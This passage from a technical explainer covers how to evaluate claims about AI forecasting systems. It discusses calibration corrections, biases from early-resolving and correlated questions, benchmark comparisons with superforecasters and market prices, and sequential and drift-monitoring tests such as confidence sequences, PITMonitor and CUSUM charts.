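Multiplying the log-odds by $\sqrt3$ turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 95% into 99.4%. The factor was taken from earlier theoretical work instead of being fitted, to avoid tailoring it to the test.

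Their comparison of methods shows how well such corrections carry over to other questions. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, the Brier score was 0.1140 without correction and 0.1076 with the fixed factor. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.1071 when fitted to the other questions in the benchmark, but only to 0.1104, about half the improvement, when fitted to an older collection of questions.

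The fixed factor is not entirely independent of the test either, because the researchers chose Platt scaling after comparing several methods on these questions. The correction also helps only while the system's forecasts are too close to 50%. If a new base model gives well-calibrated forecasts of 80%, the correction turns them into overconfident forecasts of 92%.

Murphy fits the correction to the data, with a separate shift for each source of questions. It fits each question's correction using all the other questions, so no outcome affects its own correction. But the 400 questions come from two rounds two weeks apart, and only 355 are distinct. When a question appears twice, the fit for one copy can use the other copy.

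The correction made no clear difference overall for the main version of BLF. For a version with a cheaper model, it reduced the estimated ECE from 0.055 to 0.043 on 791 outcomes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with evenly spread forecasts would have an estimated ECE of about 0.036 from noise alone, so we can't infer much about the true error from either figure.

### Sixty-four live markets

Alur and colleagues also ran their system on open markets during one week in August 2025, so the outcomes could not have leaked to it. By August 26, 64 of the markets had closed. The system's Brier score on them was 0.1002, compared with 0.1111 for the market price, but the researchers say that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

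A rough calculation shows why. Let $m$ be the market price. On one question, the difference between the two Brier scores is

$$(p-y)^2-(m-y)^2 = (p-m)(p+m-2y).$$

If the market price is the true probability, the outcome alone gives this difference a variance of $4(p-m)^2\,m(1-m)$. On the markets that were still open, $(p-m)^2$ averaged 0.0522, and the average of $m(1-m)$ should be close to the market's own Brier score of 0.111. If the two factors are unrelated, the variance is about 0.023 and the standard deviation about 0.15. Averaged over 64 independent markets, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.037, more than three times the observed 0.011. A difference of 0.011 would exceed its margin of error only with about 750 markets, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 1,500.

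The sample provides even less evidence about calibration. With 64 outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 17 percentage points for the overall average gap, even before the forecasts are divided into bands.

### Events that resolve early

The 64 markets were also the first to close, which can bias a record whether or not the test is live. Suppose that in January a forecaster gives 30% to each of 100 questions of the form "Will X happen by the end of December?", and that 30% is the correct probability for each. By the end of June, 15 of the events have happened, so those questions have resolved and the other 85 remain open.

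| Date | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Share of yes among resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| Just before the deadline | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| After the deadline | 30 | 70 | 30% |

In June, the record contains 15 resolved questions, and the event happened in all 15, although each forecast was 30%. If these were ordinary forecasts, the chance of this would be about one in 70 million. A gambler who bets as if the probability were 60% doubles their wealth with each event and has more than 20 times their starting stake after the fifth, which would wrongly count as refuting a perfect forecaster. The error comes from checking only the questions that resolved by June. Whether a question has resolved by then depends on its outcome, and a rule for choosing which forecasts to check must never do so.

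An evaluator can fix this by counting each question only at its deadline, even if the answer is known earlier. This batch then adds nothing to the record in June and 30 events out of 100 questions in January. To get results sooner, the evaluator can also have the system forecast in advance the chance that each event happens by June. All 100 of those forecasts, say 15% each, then count in June.

The bias can last a long time in a running service. Suppose a service opens 100 such questions every month, each with a deadline one year away, and the events arrive at a steady rate. After 18 months, 865 questions have resolved, 375 of them (43%) yes. Of the 700 questions past their deadline, 210 (30%) resolved yes. For questions such as "Will the minister stay in office until December?", the bias is toward "no", because only a "no" can come early.

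In a backtest, early resolution can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question has resolved and that the test takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had resolved early in this way. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible outcome could have been confirmed by the time of the test, which has the same effect as waiting for the deadline.

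Neither evaluation fully does this. Alur and colleagues' own benchmark consists of 322 markets selected because they resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025, including some that resolved before their deadline. The system saw only the official deadline, so it could not work out the answer from the dates, but the selection favours events that happened early.

Murphy used the market questions that had resolved by April 10, 2026, about 100 of the roughly 250 in each round. Only 25 of these 200 questions resolved yes, so early events can make up at most 12.5% of the record, but they could still matter for low forecasts. If ten of the 25 happened early and had deadlines after April 10, leaving them out would reduce the share that resolved yes from 12.5% to 7.9%. BLF's questions about data series avoid the problem because they resolve on fixed dates.

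### A hundred questions about one election

Suppose that two parties are equally likely to win an election and that 100 other events depend on the result. Each event has a 66% chance of happening if the first party wins and a 34% chance if the second does. A forecaster who gives each event a 50% chance before the election has every probability right. But either about 66 or about 34 of the events will happen, so a test that treats them as independent will reject calibration almost nine times in ten.

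In this example any two outcomes have a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.1. If $n$ forecast errors have the same variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is as noisy as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. For $n=100$ and $\rho=0.1$, this effective sample size is about 9.

| Correlation | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | Upper limit for any number |
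|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Writing 900 more questions about the same election adds almost no information. A hundred questions on each of ten unrelated elections, with the same correlation within each, give about as much information as 92 independent questions.

Asking about the same market on several dates has a similar effect. Alur and colleagues asked about each of their 322 markets on five dates and report 1,610 questions, but these have at most 322 independent outcomes. The margin on the overall average gap is therefore at least 7.6 points instead of 3.4. In *TimeSeek*, Lee and colleagues score 15,000 forecasts against the outcomes of 150 markets. Testing more models does not add outcomes either, and the models tend to miss on the same events. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*,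 the average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.62 on the later questions.

Negatively correlated outcomes can make a forecaster look better than it is. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, whichever of them is elected.

They also warn that when many questions depend on the same event, a system can score well by gambling on it. A system that treated one election result as certain in 2024 would have had about an even chance of an excellent score on questions about 2025, so the top scorer among many systems is likely to be an overconfident one that got lucky. They recommend several backtests with different starting dates, so that each major event is still unknown in only one of them.

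### Which questions

The mix of subjects affects calibration even if every forecast is free of leaks. In the earlier example, events forecast at 70% happened 80% of the time in politics and 60% of the time in economics, so the forecaster looked perfectly calibrated on a test split evenly between the two. If four fifths of a customer's questions are about economics and the rest are about politics, events forecast at 70% will happen only 64% of the time.

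Benchmarks often have unusual mixes of questions. Paleka and colleagues found that about half of the 6,402 questions in a version of ForecastBench came from a single database of armed conflicts. Questions that developers write afterwards from news reports are biased towards events that happened, because newspapers mostly report those. One such dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes/no questions in that dataset correctly.

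Performance can differ more between subjects than between systems. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports, while the Claude models it compares differed by at most 0.009. Part of the gap between weather and sports reflects how predictable the subjects are, so the gap alone does not show that calibration differs.

A test may also give a forecaster information that it won't have in actual use. BLF normally sees the current market price when it answers market questions. Without that price, its Brier score on them worsens from about 0.023 to 0.052, according to Murphy's figures before the final correction. The results for market questions are therefore not a reliable guide for a customer who asks about something that no market covers.

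### What a live record adds

A developer can avoid most of these problems by pre-registering a live test. Before the first forecast, the developer publishes the rule for choosing questions, their deadlines, the sources that will resolve them, the system version with its final correction, and the statistical test. The service then publishes each forecast with a time stamp before anyone knows the outcome.

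This rules out leaks from training data and from search. It also prevents the developer from dropping unfavorable questions later or scoring a revised forecast in place of the original, as happened in World Monitor's record. The developer also can't fit the correction to the outcomes that test it. An evaluator can monitor the results with a betting test, using the methods for overlapping questions.

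Even with pre-registration, outcomes can still be correlated or recorded incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions resolved by a language model with web search. If 3% of true "yes" answers and 3% of true "no" answers are recorded incorrectly, events with a true chance of 1% will seem to happen 3.9% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to check the recorded answers for rare events, especially every "yes".

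Applying the result to later questions still requires an assumption, even if nobody changes the system. Suppose a live record establishes that the average gap was below 5 percentage points. Next year, nine tenths of the questions resemble the old ones and have the same average gap, while the rest concern something new, such as a war in a region the record didn't cover. In the worst case, the average gap could reach $0.9\times 5 + 0.1\times 100 = 14.5$ points. Users can reduce this risk by asking only about subjects and time spans that the record covers.

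## "It forecasts as well as the best humans or the market"

Claims like this one are about accuracy, usually measured by the Brier score. Part of that score is miscalibration, and the rest is the refinement score, which has two parts of its own. Let $\bar y$ be the share of all events that happened and $\bar y(p)$ the share among those forecast at $p$. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\text{average of }(\bar y(p)-p)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\text{average of }(\bar y(p)-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

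Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the forecaster's groups lie from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate, so it depends only on the questions.

Suppose three forecasters each answer 100 questions, and half of the events happen. Each forecaster gives a high probability to 50 questions and a low one to the other 50.

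| Forecaster | Forecasts | Share that happened | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| D | 95% and 5% | 80% and 20% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |
| E | 55% and 45% | 90% and 10% | 0.1225 | 0.16 | 0.2125 |

D scores clearly better than C, although C is perfectly calibrated and D is off by 15 points every time. C and E score almost the same, although E is off by 35 points. An AI system can therefore match the score of a well-calibrated human and still give badly calibrated probabilities.

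Comparing scores from different sets of questions is misleading because of the uncertainty term. Forecasting the base rate every time scores 0.25 if half the events happen and 0.09 if a tenth do. A fair comparison uses the same questions for every forecaster or corrects for difficulty.

### Superforecasters from 2024

The best-known comparison with elite humans is ForecastBench. Half of its questions are about data series such as share prices, and the other half, the market questions, come from prediction platforms. In July 2026 its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several language models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which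 no named AI system had done before.

"Parity" here means that a test found no significant difference. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these values is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but a small or noisy sample could hide a real difference. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It also warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the statistical extrapolation from them becomes less reliable with time.

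Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects to that human baseline in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI matches the best humans, but not to the narrower claim that AI matches what these people did in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but Good Judgment expects that another round of the same kind would only "reset the clock".

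Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but, according to its reasoning, relied on market trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, by the company's account, superforecasters gave the cut a 100% probability while the market probability was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one such success is weak evidence. A gambler who bet everything on their forecast at a market price of 92% would have multiplied their wealth by 1.09, and would need 36 such wins in a row to multiply it by 20.

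### What copying the price earns

ForecastBench shows every forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so anyone can get a decent score on market questions by repeating that price. Some of the superforecasters mentioned these prices in their explanations. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions.

A pseudonymous author, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying earns. For each market question, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's own. Let $a$ be the average of these differences, so that a negative $a$ means the forecaster did better than the market. The published index is

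$$100\,\bigl(1-\sqrt{C+a}\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the market's own average Brier score, 0.0769 on August 11, 2026. Copying the due-date price gives $a=0$. The price in the instructions is ten days older and scores 0.0076 worse.

| Forecaster | $a$ | Index |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 0.158 | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 0.025 | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 0.0076 | 70.9 |
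| Copying the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, so the simple models added almost nothing without the market price. When given the price, they did worse than if they had submitted it unchanged. Because these models are basic, their results don't show how Cassi's system would do without prices. But the table shows that a system can come within five points of the superforecasters on this index without making its own forecast.

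Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for the number of tests and keep the expected share of false findings below 5%. After the correction, 442 entries scored significantly worse than the market and none significantly better. For one entry to count as significantly better, its p-value would have to be about 0.0001 or less, and for two to count, both would have to be at most 0.0002. The two best entries were Cassi's system, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters, with 0.017. Chance alone could explain two results like these. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of them had any real advantage, roughly two would still appear significantly better in uncorrected tests.

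Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the newer due-date price. A system that copied the price in its instructions would have $a=0.0076$ and, with enough questions, would count as a loser. The published index allows a fairer comparison. Copying the older price scores 70.9 on it, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. Some systems may have looked up the current price themselves, and for those the due-date price is the right standard.

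Arguably, the two best p-values need no correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks before this analysis. The argument holds for the superforecasters, who have been ForecastBench's human standard since 2024. It is much weaker for Cassi's system, which drew attention in July because it led the same leaderboard, largely on the same questions.

The reanalysis also gives a 95% interval for $a$ of −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi's system and −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. They answered different questions, so the errors in the two estimates are roughly independent, and the difference (Cassi's system minus the superforecasters) is −0.005 with a margin of about 0.024. Cassi's system could therefore be worse than the superforecasters by up to 0.02, which is more than the superforecasters' estimated lead over the market. The superforecasters' estimate is based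 on only 57 resolved market questions.

Subtracting the market's score doesn't make different sets of questions fully comparable either. Dominus found that forecasters did better relative to the market on questions where the price was near 50% than on those where it was near 0% or 100%. Correcting for this hardly changed $a$ for the superforecasters' mix of questions, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The superforecasters' index also fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because $C$ rose by 37%, even though their forecasts hadn't changed. A new system's index is therefore on a different scale from an old human one.

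### The same questions for humans and bots

Metaculus avoids several of these problems in its FutureEval tournaments, where professional forecasters ("Pros") and AI bots answer the same questions during the same weeks. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, compares ten Pros with the ten best bots on 99 shared questions from spring 2026. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, and Metaculus chose the bot team by results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots were selected.

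For yes/no questions, each side's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The bots' head-to-head score is

$$100\,\ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{Pros' probability for what happened}}.$$

A gap of zero means equal performance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap in summer than in spring. The summer interval in the table was back-calculated from the published p-value of 0.935.

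| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

Bots have improved since 2025. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had won every Metaculus contest "by a large margin", but they did not do so in either 2026 season.

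In spring, individual Pros still did better than individual bots, and nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four Pros did. The Pro team also outscored the bot team on 64% of the spring questions, which would happen less than one time in 100 if each side were equally likely to win each question. However, a forecaster can win more questions and still be less accurate. Suppose that events happen 80% of the time, and one forecaster always gives 80% while a rival always gives 85%. The rival wins four questions out of five but loses so heavily on the fifth that it scores an average of 0.9 points per question less than the first forecaster.

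### From "no significant difference" to parity

In the last quarter of 2024, bots averaged −8.9 against Pros. The difference was not statistically significant because the confidence interval included zero. But the interval also included a deficit of almost 19 points, so the result does not show that bots were as good as Pros.

To certify parity, an evaluator must first choose a margin, the largest difference that still counts as "as good as", and then test the hypothesis that the bots trail by at least that much. The lower end of the 95% interval gives the smallest margin the evaluator can certify, with an error rate of 2.5%. For spring 2026 this is 4.87 points. To claim that neither side is ahead by more than the margin, the evaluator also needs the upper end to lie within it, as it does here. The summer average is closer to zero, but its interval is wider, so the smallest margin the evaluator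 can certify is about 6.5 points.

A margin of 4.87 points means that, on a geometric average, the bots gave the actual outcome at least 95% of the probability the Pros gave it. This still leaves room for considerable miscalibration. Suppose the Pros' probabilities are exactly right and the bots always say 80%. If the events happen 70% of the time, the bots lose 2.8 points per question to the Pros. The loss reaches 4.87 points only if the events happen about 67% of the time. So the spring result does not rule out an error of 13 percentage points on every question.

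A tighter margin would need many questions, because the spring interval implies that the score varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points. If two teams are equally good, an evaluator who tests each direction at 5% needs around 700 questions for an 80% chance of certifying that they are within two points of each other, and about 2,800 for a margin of one point. The Metaculus Cup, where humans and bots compete individually, has only about fifty questions per season. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls the two sides a "statistical dead heat" there, but this reflects how little such a tournament can distinguish. Even if scores varied only as much as they did between the spring teams, fifty questions would leave a margin of error of five points either way. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting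 company Preseen, calls recent successes of this kind "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

On a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is also 100 times the log growth in the wealth of a gambler who backs the bots' probability at the Pros' odds. Bots averaged −2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions in spring, so a gambler who backed the Pros' probability at the bots' odds would have turned 1 into $e^{63\times 0.0251}\approx 4.9$. That is well short of the threshold of 20, and even 20 would not have been valid evidence without an adjustment, because many questions were open at the same time.

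### A comparison that runs every day

FutureEval's intervals suit a tournament with one final count, but ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night. According to Dominus, Cassi's system first passed the superforecasters on market questions on June 29, and the announcement came less than three weeks later. If people watch a leaderboard until one forecaster passes another and then report it, an ordinary p-value understates how often chance alone would produce such a result.

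Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, solve this problem with a confidence sequence for the difference between two forecasters' scores. Let the first forecaster give $p_i$ and the second $q_i$, and let

$$d_i = (q_i-y_i)^2-(p_i-y_i)^2$$

be the first forecaster's advantage in Brier score on question $i$. Let $\delta_i$ be the expected value of $d_i$ given everything known just before the outcome. The quantity of interest is the average expected advantage so far,

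$$\Delta_t = \frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t \delta_i.$$

It can change with every question, since one forecaster may improve or the questions may become harder. An evaluator sees only $\hat\Delta_t$, the average of the $d_i$. The sum of the differences $d_i-\delta_i$ is a martingale, but it can go below zero, so Ville's inequality does not apply to it directly. Choe and Ramdas turn it into a kind of wealth:

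$$L_t(\lambda) = \exp\Bigl(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^t (d_i-\delta_i) - \psi(\lambda)\,V_t\Bigr),\qquad V_t=\sum_{i=1}^t (d_i-\hat\Delta_{i-1})^2,$$

with $\psi(\lambda)=\tfrac14\bigl(-\ln(1-2\lambda)-2\lambda\bigr)$ and $\lambda$ between 0 and ½. The exponential keeps the wealth positive but would make it grow on average. The term with $V_t$, which measures how much the differences vary, takes away at least that much growth. The expected wealth therefore never rises, which is all that Ville's inequality requires.

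For any proposed value of $\Delta_t$, the evaluator can compute the wealth, averaged over many values of $\lambda$. The values for which this average stays below 40 give a lower limit for $\Delta_t$, and the same calculation with the forecasters exchanged gives an upper limit. (The threshold is 40 instead of 20 because each limit is allowed half of the 5% error probability.) With 95% probability, the interval between the limits contains $\Delta_t$ at all times simultaneously. This holds even if the forecasters change their methods and the events are not independent or equally predictable.

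The same wealth yields an e-process for the hypothesis that the first forecaster has never been better on average. If that is true, the sum of the $\delta_i$ is never positive. Leaving it out of the formula can then only lower the wealth, and what remains contains nothing unknown:

$$E_t(\lambda)=\exp\Bigl(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^t d_i-\psi(\lambda)\,V_t\Bigr).$$

Choe and Ramdas used the method to compare win probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds for all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. At the end, the interval for FiveThirtyEight's advantage was −0.00265 to −0.00062, so the odds had been better. The interval had moved below zero after about 10,000 games. The final e-value against the hypothesis that the odds were no better was 2,979.

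The difference is tiny. The interval excludes zero, so FiveThirtyEight was worse than the market, but by less than 0.003. Baseball is so unpredictable that always answering 50% was only about 0.009 worse than the market's odds, so FiveThirtyEight achieved roughly four fifths of the market's improvement over that baseline. A defensive forecaster, which used only teams' past results and corrected its own errors, did no better than the baseline.

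The interval is so narrow because of the term $V_t$, which measures how much the differences $d_i$ vary. An evaluator who assumed only that $d_i$ lies between −1 and 1 would have a margin of about 0.019 after 25,165 games, almost twenty times as wide. When two forecasters mostly agree, the differences are small, so a method that measures their variation can detect small advantages. The same holds for an AI system that stays close to the market price.

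### Better on average or better sometimes

Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel had proposed a simpler test in 2022, which Choe and Ramdas compare with their own. The hypothesis is that the first forecaster has no expected advantage on any question. Let $\ell_i$ be the amount by which the first forecaster loses if the outcome goes against them. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied on each question by

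$$1+\lambda\,\frac{d_i}{\ell_i},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

Suppose the first forecaster gives 80% and the second 70%. The first gains 0.05 if the event happens and loses 0.15 if it doesn't. With $\lambda=0.5$, the factors are 1.17 and 0.5. The bet is fair if the event's true chance is 75%, halfway between the two forecasts. In general, testing whether one forecaster has the better Brier score means betting on that forecaster at odds set by the midpoint.

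These e-values can grow large even when the first forecaster is worse overall. In an example from Choe and Ramdas, one forecaster is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on all other days. The hypothesis that this forecaster is never better is false, so a powerful test will reject it, and a careless reader may take the rejection as proof that this forecaster is better overall.

Rain forecasts for European airports show the same difference. Choe and Ramdas compared pairs of methods for correcting raw weather-model output. For Frankfurt, they found strong evidence that one method had been better than another at some time between 2012 and 2017, but not that it had been better on average. For Brussels, the same method's average lead was already statistically clear in 2012, was not clear from late 2012 to late 2015, and became clear again in 2016.

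Someone deciding whether to replace the market price with an AI forecast needs the average comparison. Someone who already uses the market price and wants to know whether an AI forecast ever improves on it can use Henzi and Ziegel's test. A rejection means that the AI's forecast was the better guide on some questions, but finding out which ones takes further testing.

### An anytime-valid leaderboard

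With many forecasters, an evaluator can maintain a sequential model confidence set, a list that, with 95% probability, always includes the system with the best average expected score so far. The evaluator can build it by running a confidence sequence for every pair and removing a system whenever an interval shows that a rival is better. A removed system can return if its average recovers. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so each pair gets an error rate of 0.11% instead of 5%, which makes the intervals about 1.4 times as wide. Early on, the list will include nearly every system, but it is still more informative than a ranking from first to tenth, which suggests differences that the data cannot support.

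The leaderboard should also compare each system with the market price it could have copied. Dividing the 5% error probability among 527 entries widens each interval only by a factor of about 1.6. Wang and Ramdas's procedure for limiting the share of false findings also works here, even though all the entries depend on the same events. At a 5% limit, each of the $k$ entries named as winners needs an e-value of at least $10{,}540/k$.

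The claim "as good as the market" needs a margin that the evaluator has fixed in advance. With a margin of 0.01 in Brier score, the leaderboard could report results like these:

| Interval for the system's advantage over the market | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −0.030 to 0.020 | undecided |
| −0.006 to 0.004 | as good as the market, within 0.01 |
| −0.008 to −0.001 | worse than the market, but by less than 0.01 |
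| 0.002 to 0.015 | better than the market |

Most systems would probably stay "undecided" for a long time. In the test of Bridgewater's forecaster on 64 live markets, the difference from the market price had a standard deviation of about 0.15 per question. At that level of variation, narrowing an ordinary confidence interval to ±0.01 would take about 860 independent questions, and a confidence sequence would need at least 2,100. Even then, the verdict would be parity only if the estimated difference were almost exactly zero.

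Overlapping questions are harder to handle, and ForecastBench publishes hundreds at once. Splitting the record into $k$ parts, as in the betting test, and averaging their intervals makes the resulting interval at least $\sqrt k$ times as wide. Choe and Ramdas say that finding a better confidence sequence for forecasts made several steps ahead is an open problem.

A comparison with humans also requires people to keep answering the same questions as the machines. Good Judgment proposes a public contest of this kind, with continual updates and questions from decision makers. If people forecast only once every two years, the uncertainty in the human score stops shrinking when their last question resolves, even if the AI systems keep answering more questions.

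## "It is still calibrated since it was deployed"

A developer who makes this claim a year after launch may mean that the system's probabilities are right today, or only that they are as good as they were at launch. If events that the system puts at 80% have happened 70% of the time in every month since launch, its calibration has not changed, but it has been miscalibrated throughout. If the developer then corrects this bias, the change makes the system calibrated.

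An evaluator has to decide whether to monitor the claim "calibrated now" or the claim "unchanged". To test the first, they compare recent outcomes with the stated probabilities. To test the second, they compare the recent relation between forecasts and outcomes with the earlier one, whether or not the forecaster was calibrated then.

### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which monitors whether a forecaster's calibration has changed. It uses probability integral transform (PIT) values, which show where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. For a yes/no question with forecast $p$, an evaluator can draw a random number between 0 and $1-p$ if the event does not happen, and between $1-p$ and 1 if it does. If the forecasts are correct, these numbers are uniform between 0 and 1. If events forecast at 80% happen only 70% of the time, their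 numbers fall below 0.2 30% of the time instead of 20%.

PITMonitor does not test whether the PIT values are uniform. It ranks each new value among all the values so far. If the values are independent and their distribution never changes, the tenth value is equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between, whatever the distribution is. This is why a steady bias passes. With $R_t$ for the rank of value $t$ and $V_t$ for a random number between 0 and 1, the relative position

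$$r_t = \frac{R_t-1+V_t}{t}$$

is uniform between 0 and 1 as long as nothing changes.

A gambler then bets on where the next position will fall. The range from 0 to 1 has $B$ equal bins, and each bin starts with a count of one. If the next position falls in bin $b$, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

$$e_t = B\,\frac{c_b}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where $c_b$ is the count in that bin before the new position is added. Bins that have been hit often pay more. If positions are uniform, the average payout is exactly 1, so the bet is fair.

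Nobody knows when a change will come, so PITMonitor divides the starting money among gamblers who begin at every possible time $\tau$. The share for time $\tau$ is $w_\tau = 1/(\tau(\tau+1))$, which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, adding up to 1. The total wealth of those who have begun is

$$M_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} w_\tau \prod_{s=\tau}^{t} e_s, \qquad\text{or}\qquad M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1}+w_t).$$

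The monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance that it ever raises an alarm is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change happened by finding the point after which the positions are least uniform.

An alarm can mean that the forecasts got worse or that they improved. A new mix of questions can also trigger it if the system's errors differ between subjects. The 5% guarantee depends on independent PIT values, so a hundred questions about one election can cause a false alarm.

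### A comparison with ADWIN

Farran trained a neural network on 10,000 simulated examples, then used PITMonitor to monitor it on 10,000 streams. Each stream had 2,500 examples before a change and 2,500 after it, and monitoring stopped at the first alarm. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all of the other 96.2%.

ADWIN, a widely used detector from 2007, did better on this test. It detected 99.1% of the changes, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams, and was faster in all three scenarios:

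| Type of change | PITMonitor, mean delay | ADWIN, mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, over 500 examples | 189 | 27 |
| In three steps, each affecting more of the inputs | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN keeps a window of recent data and checks whether the average of a signal, such as error size, differs between the window's older and newer parts. It limits false alarms within one window, but the number of windows grows with the stream. If false alarms continued at the rate seen here, the chance of at least one would reach about 30% after 100,000 stable examples. A stable stretch of 2,500 examples is too short to show this increase.

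The simulated changes also suited ADWIN because they altered the relation between inputs and outcomes, which made the network's errors larger. A detector that tracks only the size of errors can miss a system that becomes overconfident without becoming less accurate. But an evaluator who needs a quick warning and does not need a guarantee has good reason to run ADWIN alongside PITMonitor. With their default settings, four of the other six detectors in the comparison raised false alarms in at least 90% of streams, which would have made them useless.

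### Cumulative sum charts

Quality engineers have used cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts since the 1950s to notice when a production process drifts. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapt them to test "calibrated now". The evaluator first chooses an error worth detecting, by setting $\delta$ and $\gamma$ in

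$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \delta\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $q$ is what the event's chance would be if the forecast $p$ had this error. A $\delta$ of ½ halves the odds, which turns a forecast of 80% into 67%. A $\gamma$ below 1 moves every forecast toward 50%, which is the right correction for overconfidence. The chart then tracks

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t),$$

where $W_t$ is $\ln(q/p)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ if it does not.

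Without the zero, $S_t$ would be the logarithm of the wealth of a gambler who bets against the forecaster using $q$. With the zero, someone tops up the gambler's wealth to 1 whenever it drops below 1. For a forecast of 80% and $\delta=½$, a "no" adds 0.51 to $S_t$ and a "yes" subtracts 0.18. If the true chance is 80%, these changes average −0.044 per question, so $S_t$ stays near zero. If the true chance drops to 70%, they average +0.026, so $S_t$ tends to rise.

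In simulations, Franck and colleagues set the alarm limits so that a calibrated forecaster had a 0.5% chance of causing a false alarm at any given time point. The average time to a false alarm was 205 to 234 time points. When the odds were wrong by a factor of two, or the forecasts were too extreme or too cautious by a similar factor, the average time to an alarm was 14 to 43 time points.

Another test used an image classifier trained to tell vehicles from animals, with birds and planes left out of the training data. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 images. From image 3,501, half the images showed birds or planes, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533. This chart was designed to detect overconfidence. A chart for events happening more often than forecast also detected the change, but the charts for underconfidence and for events happening less often than forecast did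 not. An evaluator who does not know how calibration will fail therefore needs several charts, and has to allow for the additional false alarms.

### Two promises about false alarms

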